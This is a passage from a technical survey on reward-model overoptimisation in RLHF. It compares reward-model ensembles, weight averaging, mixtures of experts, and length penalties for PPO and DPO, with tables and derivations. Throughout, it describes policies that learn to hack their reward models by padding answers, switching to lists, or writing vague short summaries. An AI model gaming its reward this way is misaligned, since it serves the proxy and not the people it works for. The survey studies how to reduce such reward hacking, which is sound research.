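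Increasing the ensemble from three to four members improved performance noticeably, but adding a fifth hardly helped. Choosing the best single model in advance instead of using an ensemble is difficult, because validation loss did not predict which models would overoptimise. The member with the highest validation loss avoided overoptimisation in best-of-n, while others with lower losses overoptimised.

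Coste and colleagues did not measure answer length, but they printed a few samples. In one example, ensembles reduced the padding but did not remove it or make the answers accurate. The prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle, and the PPO policy trained on a single reward model wrote about 200 words, most of them repeating that the airport was a major hub. The three policies trained on ensembles wrote about 55, 110 and 115 words with much less repetition. Two of these three policies placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 and 70 miles away, although it is about 14 miles from the city centre. The best-of-n answers had at most about 35 words.

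These experiments trained the reward models only once. In practice, developers often collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process with the same gold model and 1,000 new instructions per round. In some runs they combined the reward models from successive rounds by taking the mean or the minimum. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked far better than the other ways of handling the data. A little overoptimisation remained after four rounds whichever options they chose.

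### Tests with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human labels. They used T5, a family of language models from Google, in three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size they pretrained five models and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks:

- TL;DR: summarising posts from the website Reddit, with labels that show which of two summaries people preferred.
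- Helpfulness: writing an assistant's next reply in a conversation, also with preference labels.
- XSum/NLI: summarising news articles, with a reward for summaries that the article supports.

The 25 reward models for each preference task were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, but they often chose different answers. When two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% of the time if they did not.

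Choosing the best of 64 summaries instead of a random one raised the reward by 2.21 when scored by the reward model used to choose it, by 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining, and by 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when models with different pretraining did the scoring. Models with the same pretraining shared about half of this excess, so a fine-tune ensemble removes less of it than a pretrain ensemble does.

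To evaluate the ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a larger model, T5-XXL, on the same labels. The table shows how often T5-XXL scored the chosen answer above one from the policy before optimisation. Each answer was chosen from 64 samples on TL;DR and 32 on Helpfulness. Both kinds of ensemble averaged the scores of five members.

| Reward model | TL;DR, 220M | TL;DR, 770M | TL;DR, 3B | Helpfulness, 220M | Helpfulness, 770M | Helpfulness, 3B |
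|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 75.9% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat single models at every size, and pretrain ensembles did best throughout. The gains were modest compared with the effect of model size. Five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model on TL;DR and slightly better on Helpfulness, though together they had somewhat more parameters.

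T5-XXL learned from the same labels as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on these labels. PaLM 2 also preferred the answers chosen by ensembles to those chosen by single models. The advantage of pretrain over fine-tune ensembles in best-of-n was statistically significant on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness.

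RLHF moved the policies much further from their starting point, and overoptimisation became visible. The next table gives T5-XXL's average score on Helpfulness for policies trained with the smallest reward models, again using the mean.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
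| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, using five models instead of one makes little difference. As the penalty weakens, the score falls first for single models and last for the pretrain ensemble, which works with about half the coefficient that a single model needs. With larger reward models, T5-XXL's scores for the pretrain ensembles did not fall at any coefficient tested. However, win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell in more of the runs as the policies moved further away, so T5-XXL's scores do not seem to reflect all of the damage.

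On XSum/NLI the ensembles improved results only slightly, and the two kinds performed about equally. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the policy could easily get a high score from every reward model for this task by writing very short summaries.

### How much the rule matters

The choice of aggregation rule mattered less here than in the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues. For the 3-billion-parameter pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, best-of-n win rates ranged from 88.3% for the minimum to 90.0% for the mean. The conservative rules did slightly better only with the smallest models on TL;DR.

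Penalising disagreement among an ensemble's reward models does not reliably improve on using their mean reward. In one RLHF setting, with the smallest reward models on Helpfulness and a KL coefficient of 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowered the pretrain ensemble's score from 1.22 to 0.64 but raised the fine-tune ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24.

Afrin and Shihab got a similar result with five evaluator models, which chose among 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The best single evaluator chose a correct solution for 9 problems. Choosing by the mean score of all five gave a correct solution for 12, and choosing by the minimum score gave 13. These differences are too small to be statistically reliable. Compared with the average single evaluator, using all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3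 to 5.8). Only 3% of the solutions were correct, so the evaluators had few correct ones to find.

### Longer summaries and more lists

Eisenstein and colleagues examined what the policies learned to write in RLHF, which average scores don't show. Using 770-million-parameter reward models, they compared the pretrain ensemble, which averaged its members' rewards, with each of its five members. They found five changes in the policies' writing that the ensemble did not prevent.

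On TL;DR, the summaries became about twice as long. In the human labels, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and both were much shorter than those the trained policy wrote. The longest passage that a summary copied from the original post also doubled in length, although the labels showed only a slight preference for copying.

On Helpfulness, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50% under the ensemble and under three of its five members. About 8% of replies in the preference data were lists, with roughly equal shares among preferred and rejected replies, so checking the labels would not have revealed a preference for lists.

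On XSum/NLI, the summaries became shorter, and fewer of them contained numbers. A short, vague summary makes fewer claims that the article might not support. This is a length bias in the opposite direction, and every member of the ensemble had it too.

Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these features only for the mean. A more conservative rule would probably have made little difference, because the members agreed with one another, as they do about answer C in the example above. The evaluation showed that the policies had moved far outside the range of the human labels and that the ensemble had not prevented this. Because the evaluation was entirely automatic, it did not measure how much readers would have minded the longer summaries or the lists.

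### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles with conservative rules practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n, and in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions, because in both studies ensembles raised the average score a larger model gave the outputs and allowed more optimisation before that score fell.

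The disagreement is partly due to the labels. The gold-reward experiments added errors by flipping labels at random, which favoured no particular feature, and their set-up cannot detect a length bias in the gold model itself. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels, so any preference for length or copying in those labels affected every member of the ensemble.

Another reason is that Coste and colleagues measured gold reward and win rates based on it, while Eisenstein and colleagues also counted specific features. In the TL;DR run with a KL coefficient of 0.01, the summaries doubled in length. The run's average score from T5-XXL was 2.04, compared with 1.85 at a coefficient of 0.03 and 0.86 at 0.1. Judged by reward alone, this run, which drifted furthest from the original policy, was the most successful of the series and showed no overoptimisation. A similar increase in length could have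 escaped notice in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

The training procedures also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence for a given KL coefficient, while Coste and colleagues tracked the reward over a fixed number of steps. A policy whose training stops early may not yet exploit all the errors in its reward model. Greater variety among the ensemble members cannot explain Coste and colleagues' more favourable result, because they used fine-tune ensembles, the weaker kind in Eisenstein and colleagues' study.

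*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging reward models works if the models come independently from the same training process and their errors average to zero for every answer. As the number of models, n, grows, the gold reward of the policy that is optimal for their mean approaches that of a policy optimised directly for the gold model. The difference shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many models.

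Length bias violates the condition that errors average to zero. If the reward models add 0.002 per word on average, a larger ensemble makes the estimated reward more precise but doesn't remove the extra 0.002 per word. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

Using models from different developers should make the members of an ensemble less alike, but it does not guarantee that their errors cancel. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for a mathematics solution is the average log-probability that four language models assign to "Yes" when judging it. The four came from different model families, and one was the policy itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy on GSM8K improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

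## Errors that ensemble members share

Reward models trained on the same preference pairs tend to overrate the same answers. Averaging their scores helps less when their errors are more strongly correlated.

### How correlation limits averaging

Suppose M reward models score many answers to one prompt. Each model's error, meaning its score minus the answer's true quality, has variance σ² across the answers, and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of a mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by M². Here there are M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the error of the mean score has variance

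[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

With ρ = 0.6, the mean of five models has an error variance of 0.68σ², about a third less than a single model's. Adding more models brings the variance closer to 0.6σ² but never below it. The table gives the variance of the mean's error as a multiple of σ².

| Correlation ρ | 1 model | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
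| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Length bias is one source of this correlation. Suppose every model adds 0.002 to an answer's reward for each word, and the answers' lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words. Length then contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to each model's error variance. If the models' other errors are independent and contribute 0.0067, ρ is 0.6. Averaging five models cuts the independent part to 0.0013 but leaves the length part at 0.01, so length's share of the error variance rises from 60% for a single model to 88% for the ensemble.

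### Why disagreement does not reveal length bias

Some ensembles subtract a penalty when their members disagree. To see what this does to length, write the score of model j for an answer of L words as

r_j = q + bL + u_j,

where q is the answer's quality, b the reward that every model adds per word, and u_j the model's own error, which does not depend on length. The mean score is q + bL + ū, where ū is the average of the u_j. Each model's distance from the mean is u_j − ū, from which L has disappeared. The spread is therefore the same at 100 words as at 1,000, and a penalty on it leaves the reward per word at b. Taking the minimum has no effect on b either, because the lowest score is q + bL plus the lowest u_j.

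In practice the models will add different amounts per word. Suppose five models agree about answers of 200 words but add 0.0016, 0.0018, 0.0020, 0.0022 and 0.0024 for each further word. Their standard deviation grows by 0.00028 per word, so subtracting it lowers the ensemble's reward per word from 0.0020 to about 0.0017. Cancelling the length reward would take a penalty seven times as strong, which would also increase the penalty for every other disagreement by the same factor. A penalty of half the variance starts out weaker and would offset the reward for an extra word only when the answer reached about 25,000 words.

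Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this result. They put all the models' scores on a common scale and assume that the errors have equal variance and that any constant a model adds for a prompt is the same for every model. The expected squared disagreement is then

σ²(1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M.

This and the variance of the mean's error add up to exactly σ², so each model's error variance splits into a part that remains after averaging and a part that shows up as disagreement. For five models with ρ = 0.6, the parts are 0.68σ² and 0.32σ², so measuring only how far the models differ misses most of the error.

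Disagreement among ensemble members does not show how much error they share. Expected disagreement is 0.32 both for five models with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6 and for five models with σ² = 0.4 and ρ = 0. The error variance of the ensemble mean is 0.68 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

An error that all ensemble members share cannot be detected from their scores alone. Afrin and Shihab show that adding any quantity h to the true quality of the answers and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If h is 0.002 for each word above the average length, the same scores are consistent with longer answers being better by that amount and with every model overrating them by that amount. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements of answers matched for content, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

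### What best-of-n can exploit

Policy training and best-of-n selection favour answers with unusually high scores, so the error on the selected answer matters more than the average error. Afrin and Shihab bound this error under two main assumptions. The first is that, for a given prompt, the errors average to zero over the candidate answers, apart from a constant. The second is that the errors are jointly sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Let v be the sub-Gaussian variance parameter for the error in the ensemble's mean score. On average, the selected answer's score then exceeds its quality by at most √(2v log n) plus the constant, and its quality falls short of the best of the n candidates by at most 2√(2v log n).

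Using an ensemble with correlated errors lowers the bound only a little. If v equals the variance of the mean's error, five models with ρ = 0.6 have the same bound with 59 candidates as a single model has with 16. For independent normal errors, the largest error among n candidates grows at the rate √(2v log n), but in other cases the actual loss may be far below the bound.

The assumptions fit best-of-n from a fixed model better than RLHF. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that react to earlier scores, provided that the errors still average to zero and keep the same tails after each step. They acknowledge that this condition can fail when the policy is being trained. A shared length bias is a likely cause of failure, because the policy moves towards longer answers, where every model's error is positive.

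Shared error is difficult to measure on real models. In an audit by Afrin and Shihab, the average error variance of four evaluators was only about 1.5 times that of their mean, as if the panel contained 1.5 independent evaluators. By the formula above, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. However, they measured errors against a separate learned judge, and random noise in that judge looks like an error that all the evaluators share. If the judge had the same length bias as the evaluators, it would instead hide that bias.

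Their remedy for the noise is to use two outside measures of quality whose errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors. An exact check of the answer and a learned judge might qualify, but two language models that both favour length would not. In their tests, two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where length bias matters most. They also derived a guarantee that estimates the shared error from pairs of answers. With the 80 pairs available for GSM8K, the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. These tests concern correctness and inflated scores, not length.

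### Bootstrap ensembles with a common origin

Researchers had evidence before the ensemble studies of 2023 that disagreement between members is a weak guide to error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles from a single pretrained language model. They gave each member its own randomly initialised output layer and its own bootstrap sample of the human comparisons of summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. For each member, every comparison had an equal chance of counting double or not at all, so each member learned from about half the data.

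They first used the ensemble for active learning, which means choosing the comparisons that people should label next. Labelling the comparisons on which the members disagree most should improve the model faster if disagreement marks the cases about which it has most to learn. With a 417-million-parameter model and a budget of 4,096 labels, neither this method nor two other selection rules did better than choosing comparisons at random.

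Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from these probabilities, trained ensembles on some of these labels, and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrapping seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

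The ensembles' predicted probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated: summaries given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. A model with a length bias can still be well calibrated against human labels, because people who favour longer summaries will choose them as often as the model predicts.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models instead. Eisenstein and colleagues later did this and found that it helped, and *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* reports that the pretraining seed strongly influences the resulting policies. Gleave and Irving tested only summarisation and did not measure length. In their second experiment, any preference for length in the model that supplied the labels would have counted as correct.

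### Averaging weights instead of scores

Pretraining several language models takes a lot of compute, and so does running several reward models on every answer. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids both by averaging the reward models' parameters instead of their scores. The reward models all derive from one pretrained model and are fine-tuned on the same preference pairs, but they differ in learning rate, dropout rate, data order and the checkpoint of the earlier supervised fine-tuning from which they start. Averaging their parameters gives a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

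Averaging the parameters of two neural networks normally produces a network that doesn't work. Averaging works for fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model because their parameters stay close enough that the averaged model is at least about as accurate as one would expect from the originals. The method therefore depends on the shared pretraining that Gleave and Irving identified as a source of shared errors.

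Ramé and colleagues found that, with clean labels, averaging two models' parameters gave almost the same accuracy as averaging their scores. When they swapped 25% of the training labels at random, averaging parameters did better on new summaries and reproduced fewer of the wrong labels. They explain this with a simplified two-layer model in which each run either learns a feature or misses it. If a run learns the feature with probability p, averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging the parameters gives it a weight proportional to p². A feature that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its weight when scores are averaged and 4% when parameters are averaged.

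A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight under both. Length is probably such a feature, since it is easy to learn and all the runs see the same labels. Ramé and colleagues liken consistency across runs to consistency across different kinds of data, which can indicate that a feature causes the preference. The analogy is weak when all the runs use one dataset, because a spurious correlation in that dataset is as consistent across runs as a real one.

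WARM improved policies by the paper's own measures. In reinforcement learning on TL;DR, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on a single reward model. Averaging more models delayed, but did not prevent, the fall in the score that a larger model gave the policy, and averaging ten models gave no higher peak score than averaging six. Because of the computation required, the paper compared WARM with score averaging only for ensembles of two.

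These results describe overall reward and win rates. PaLM-L, a language model, both labelled the training data and judged the win-rate comparisons, so if it favoured longer summaries, a policy that learned to write them would have won more often. The randomly swapped labels do not test for such a preference either. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a WARM reward model still scored biased answers above unbiased ones, and the share of biased answers rose during PPO.

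### Forcing members apart

Another approach keeps separate members but makes them small. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product BA of two much smaller matrices. Training adjusts only A and B, so an ensemble can share one large model and give each member its own A and B. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that members built this way were too similar for their disagreement to be useful, so they added a term to the training loss to make the members differ more.

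The term stacks the A matrices of all the members into one tall matrix. The rank of this matrix ranges from that of a single A, if the members are identical, to the sum of their ranks, if they are entirely different. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so Zhai and colleagues maximise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, divided by a measure of the matrix's overall size. When all the nonzero singular values are equal, this ratio is √5 times as large for five unrelated members as for five identical ones.

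During reinforcement learning, one method compares the standard deviation of the ensemble members' rewards with its average for earlier answers, then subtracts a multiple of it from the mean reward. The method uses this penalty alongside the KL penalty because the KL penalty on a single poor answer can be small or even negative if the policy makes that answer no more probable than the reference model does. The reward model's error on such an answer may still be large.

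The diversity term had a small effect on accuracy. With Llama2-7B on the Helpfulness data, an ordinary reward model matched 68.5% of held-out labels, a plain LoRA ensemble 71.0% and the diverse ensemble 72.0%. With a much smaller model on TL;DR, both ensembles reached 69.7%, against 69.4% for the ordinary model. The term had a clearer effect on disagreement among ensemble members. In the plain ensemble, disagreement rose quickly early in training, which made it hard to tell good answers from those of an overoptimised policy, while in the diverse ensemble it rose gradually as the policy drifted.

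Diversity alone did not stop overoptimisation on TL;DR. Gold reward still fell substantially when the policy was optimised for the diverse ensemble's mean, but not when the penalty on disagreement was added. Zhai and colleagues had relabelled the TL;DR pairs with the gold model, so the labels had no bias relative to the gold reward used to measure success. They report gold reward but not length. The diversity term also acts on parameters, and members with very different parameters can compute much the same function, so all five could still prefer long answers.

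### Several heads on one backbone

In the design from *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, the members share one network, or backbone, and differ only in their output layers, or heads. The backbone turns a prompt and answer into an embedding h, which is a list of numbers, and each head j computes its own score w_j · h. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that this design performs about as well as a full ensemble. That paper itself compared separate linear heads with LoRA members, and Fu and Xue (2026) report in *UMM-RM* that the LoRA members were more effective against reward hacking. Both comparisons are about overall performance.

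This design limits how much the heads can disagree about length, because they all take the same embedding as input. If the embedding represents length prominently, every head can use it. If the backbone is also frozen and the heads are trained on the same pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss has no separate local minima, so with a little regularisation, heads trained to convergence would all reach the same weights. Differences between them then come from stopping early, using different data or training the backbone as well.

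AdvPO, a method from 2024, does without the extra heads. As Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, it estimates how uncertain a reward is from the reward model's last-layer embeddings alone and lowers the policy's incentive to seek uncertain rewards. In ordinary linear regression, a comparable estimate is

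u(h) = √(hᵀ S⁻¹ h),

where S adds up the products hhᵀ over the training data. The value is small when the training data contain many embeddings that point in the same direction as h, and large when they contain few.

An estimate of this kind could show higher uncertainty for an answer far longer than any in the training data, if the answer's embedding reflects its length, even when an ensemble's members would all agree. Within the range of lengths that the data cover, the uncertainty is low and the bias remains, because the model has ample evidence that labellers chose the longer answers. Dai and colleagues caution that uncertainty estimates may become unreliable on answers unlike the training data. The estimate concerns the reward as a whole, so a high value does not indicate whether length is the cause.

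### Merging experts into one model

UMM-RM combines specialised members with WARM's low inference compute. It uses a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers have several parallel versions, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Fu and Xue copy each feed-forward layer of a fine-tuned language model into eight experts. One expert is always active and supplies a fixed 75% of the layer's output, and the router divides the rest among two, four or six of the other seven.

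After training on preference pairs, the experts are merged into a single layer by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The shared expert keeps its weight of 75%, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs sets the weights of the others. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but the merged model scores answers just as fast. An ensemble of four takes four times as long as an ordinary model for both training and scoring.

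With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the gold reward under an ordinary reward model rose early in PPO and then collapsed, while under UMM-RM it peaked higher and fell less. The UMM-RM versions trained with four or six active experts also generally kept a higher gold reward than WARM and than ensembles using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the policies' answers, the six-expert version beat the mean ensemble in 22.0% of cases, lost in 17.6% and tied in the rest. The four-expert version beat the mean ensemble in 11.8% of cases and lost in 17.1%.

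On helpfulness pairs, UMM-RM raised TinyLlama's accuracy from 44.6% to 57.6%, but that baseline warrants some caution because it is worse than guessing. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose ordinary reward model reached 65.8%, the gain was only 1.4 percentage points. It is also unclear how much merging contributes to robustness. With six active experts, the merged model's gold reward peaked and then declined, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising.

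Fu and Xue list length among the superficial patterns an expert may come to rely on, but they report accuracy, gold reward, win rates and speed, not answer length. The gold model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share any length bias. Unlike designs that train a small expert to absorb length bias, UMM-RM has no mechanism for directing it to a particular expert. If labellers favour longer answers across many kinds of instruction, the shared expert is the most likely to learn that preference, and it has the largest weight in the merged model.

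## Subtracting a length penalty

An ensemble doesn't remove a reward for length that all its members share, but a developer who knows roughly how large that reward is can subtract it. Training then maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · |y|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α is the charge per token. This needs no new data and no change to the reward model, but the developer has to choose α.

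### Choosing the charge per token

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus 0.002 for every token. On each of two prompts, the policy can give an answer of 150 tokens or one of 300, so the longer answer scores 0.3 more for its length. The extra tokens are padding on one prompt, where they lower the answer's quality by 0.1, and useful detail on the other, where they raise it by 0.2. The table shows the longer answer's reward minus the shorter one's.

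| α | Longer answer is padded | Longer answer is more detailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| 0.001 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 0.002 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.004 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

With α = 0.001 the padded answer still wins. With α = 0.002 the penalty cancels the bias, so the differences in reward equal the differences in quality. With α = 0.004 the worse, shorter answer wins on the second prompt. Any α between about 0.0013 and 0.0033 ranks both pairs correctly. If the answers in each pair differed in quality by only 0.01, α would have to lie between 0.0019 and 0.0021.

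RLHF magnifies any error in α. In the earlier example, where answer lengths follow a bell curve, a reward of 0.002 per word raised the mean from 200 to 450 words at β = 0.02. A penalty of 0.0015 per word would leave the mean at about 262 words, and a penalty of 0.0025 would lower it to about 138.

The slope of a straight line fitted to reward against length gives an estimate of α, but it includes any extra reward that longer answers get for being better.

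### Why a fixed penalty drifts out of tune

The slope equals the covariance of reward and length divided by the variance of length, both computed over the policy's current answers. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this covariance can change constantly during reinforcement learning because the policy's answers change.

Suppose the reward model adds 0.002 per token up to 300 tokens and 0.0005 per token beyond that. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the policy gains by lengthening answers shorter than 300 tokens and by shortening longer ones. Ignoring the KL penalty, answers therefore tend to settle near 300 tokens, whether or not the question needs that many. The right α can also rise during training if the policy first lengthens its answers by adding relevant detail and later by repeating itself.

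### Two tests in reinforcement learning

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested a penalty whose size follows the spread of the rewards:

R′ = R + (1 − |y|/N) · σ.

Here N is the length they did not want the policy to exceed, and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in each batch. An answer of N tokens has its reward unchanged, a shorter one gains up to σ, and a longer one loses reward. Apart from a constant, this is the simple penalty with α = σ/N. The penalty adjusts to changes in the scale of the rewards, but not to changes in the relation between reward and length.

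The penalty worked only on RLCD, the set of chat replies, where answers averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 after standard PPO and 59 before training. The reward rose from 4.4 to 5.2, compared with 5.5 under standard PPO. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred the penalised policy's answers to those of standard PPO in 44% of comparisons, while the reference model's answers won 37%. The penalty prevented nearly two-thirds of the increase in length, but it also removed nearly half the improvement in win rate. Some of that loss may reflect the simulated annotators' bias towards longer answers.

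On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training. Stricter versions of the penalty, such as one that applies only beyond a length threshold, failed in the same way. Singhal and colleagues take these failures as evidence that length plays a major part in what PPO learns. Their interpretation fits WebGPT better than Stack, where about half of the reward gain was independent of length.

Chen and colleagues treated α as a constant and tuned it. They trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each answer's reward with that of the policy's most predictable answer. For ReMax they tried six values of α from 0.000001 to 0.001, so the penalty for 100 extra tokens ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1.

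GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the original model's on 300 open-ended prompts. To allow for GPT-4's length bias, they plotted each policy's score against its average answer length and compared the methods by the best score each reached at a given length. The penalty raised this score for both algorithms, but less than ODIN did, a method that trains the reward model to separate length from quality.

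Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty did worse because it can remove only a linear relation between reward and length. They ran fewer experiments with the penalty, so they compared the methods only on training settings they had tried with all of them. Within those settings, the penalty had more runs to choose from because they tried several values of α in each. The smaller number of experiments therefore doesn't obviously explain the penalty's lower scores.

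Eight college students also compared answers from the two methods on 60 prompts at each of three lengths, from about 220 to 265 tokens. They preferred ODIN's answers at every length, and by a wider margin at the greater lengths. One printed example shows that a policy trained with a length penalty can still pad its answers. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the PPO policy trained with the penalty correctly refused, but it used 69 tokens because it also repeated the sum and offered further help. ODIN's policy used 18 tokens.

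### Penalising verbosity instead of tokens

Some reward models, such as ArmoRM and models trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, score several attributes of an answer separately, including verbosity. A developer can add up the scores and give verbosity a negative weight. Unlike a penalty on token count, this can avoid penalising a long answer to a question that needs one, if the verbosity labels describe how wordy an answer is for its prompt.

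The weight still needs tuning. Suppose a short answer scores 3.0 for helpfulness and 1.0 for verbosity, and a longer one scores 3.4 and 2.5. With a weight of −0.2 on verbosity, the longer answer's total is 0.1 higher than the short one's, but with −0.4 it is 0.2 lower. The helpfulness score may itself be biased by length, in which case part of the 0.4 difference in helpfulness is spurious, and the verbosity score can't be used to determine how much.

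### A length term for DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore start one step earlier and put the penalty into the RLHF objective from which DPO follows. Repeating the DPO derivation with r − α|y| in place of r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x),

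and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

The last term has a plus sign because it attributes part of the preference for a longer answer to length, which leaves less of that preference for the policy to learn. If α = 0.01 and two answers differ by 150 tokens, the term is 1.5 when the preferred answer is longer and −1.5 when it is shorter. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and the other terms are zero, so the predicted chance that a person chooses the preferred answer is 82% if it is the longer one and 18% if it is the shorter one. The size of the training update is proportional to the predicted chance of the opposite choice, so a pair in which people preferred the shorter answer has about 4.5 times the influence of a pair in which they preferred the longer one. Under ordinary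 DPO, both pairs would start with the same influence.

Park and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on the TL;DR summaries and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. Preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 in the dialogues, and 38 against 35 in the summaries), but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Adding the length term kept answers much closer to the reference model's length.

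GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the preferred answers in the datasets. At a given β, the length term made no statistically significant difference to the win rate, but it allowed a weaker KL constraint (a smaller β) without longer answers. Some policies trained with the term and a small β produced answers as short as those of ordinary DPO with β = 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries.

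The length term also changed how training progressed. On the dialogues with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. With the length term, the win rate rose throughout two epochs and ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with answers a little over half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

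The length penalty did not make the implicit reward independent of length. On answers from the training data, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On the trained policies' own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance, with or without the penalty. This is partly because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. On a policy's own answers, the average token adds a positive amount, so longer answers tend to have larger sums even if the policy has not learned to favour length.

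*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead proposes changing how the loss computes an answer's likelihood so that length has less influence on it.

### Less length, but still overoptimisation

The steady improvement on the dialogues suggested that length might be the main reason DPO gets worse with further training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested the same length term on TL;DR over a range of KL budgets. With Pythia 2.8B, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, with or without the term.

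For a given length, policies trained with the length term had higher win rates than those trained with ordinary DPO, but they did worse when the KL divergence was small. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the correction does not solve overoptimisation and might make it worse, since length is only one of the features a policy can exploit. GPT-4 judged these comparisons too, so a bias towards longer summaries in its judgements could explain some of the deficit at small divergences.

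They also measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward of models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length predicted it best for the smallest model and, at every size, predicted it better when the KL constraint was tighter. They hypothesise that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or a tight KL constraint. If so, the same α will be too small for one model and too large for another, even on the same data.

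### Length normalisation in SimPO

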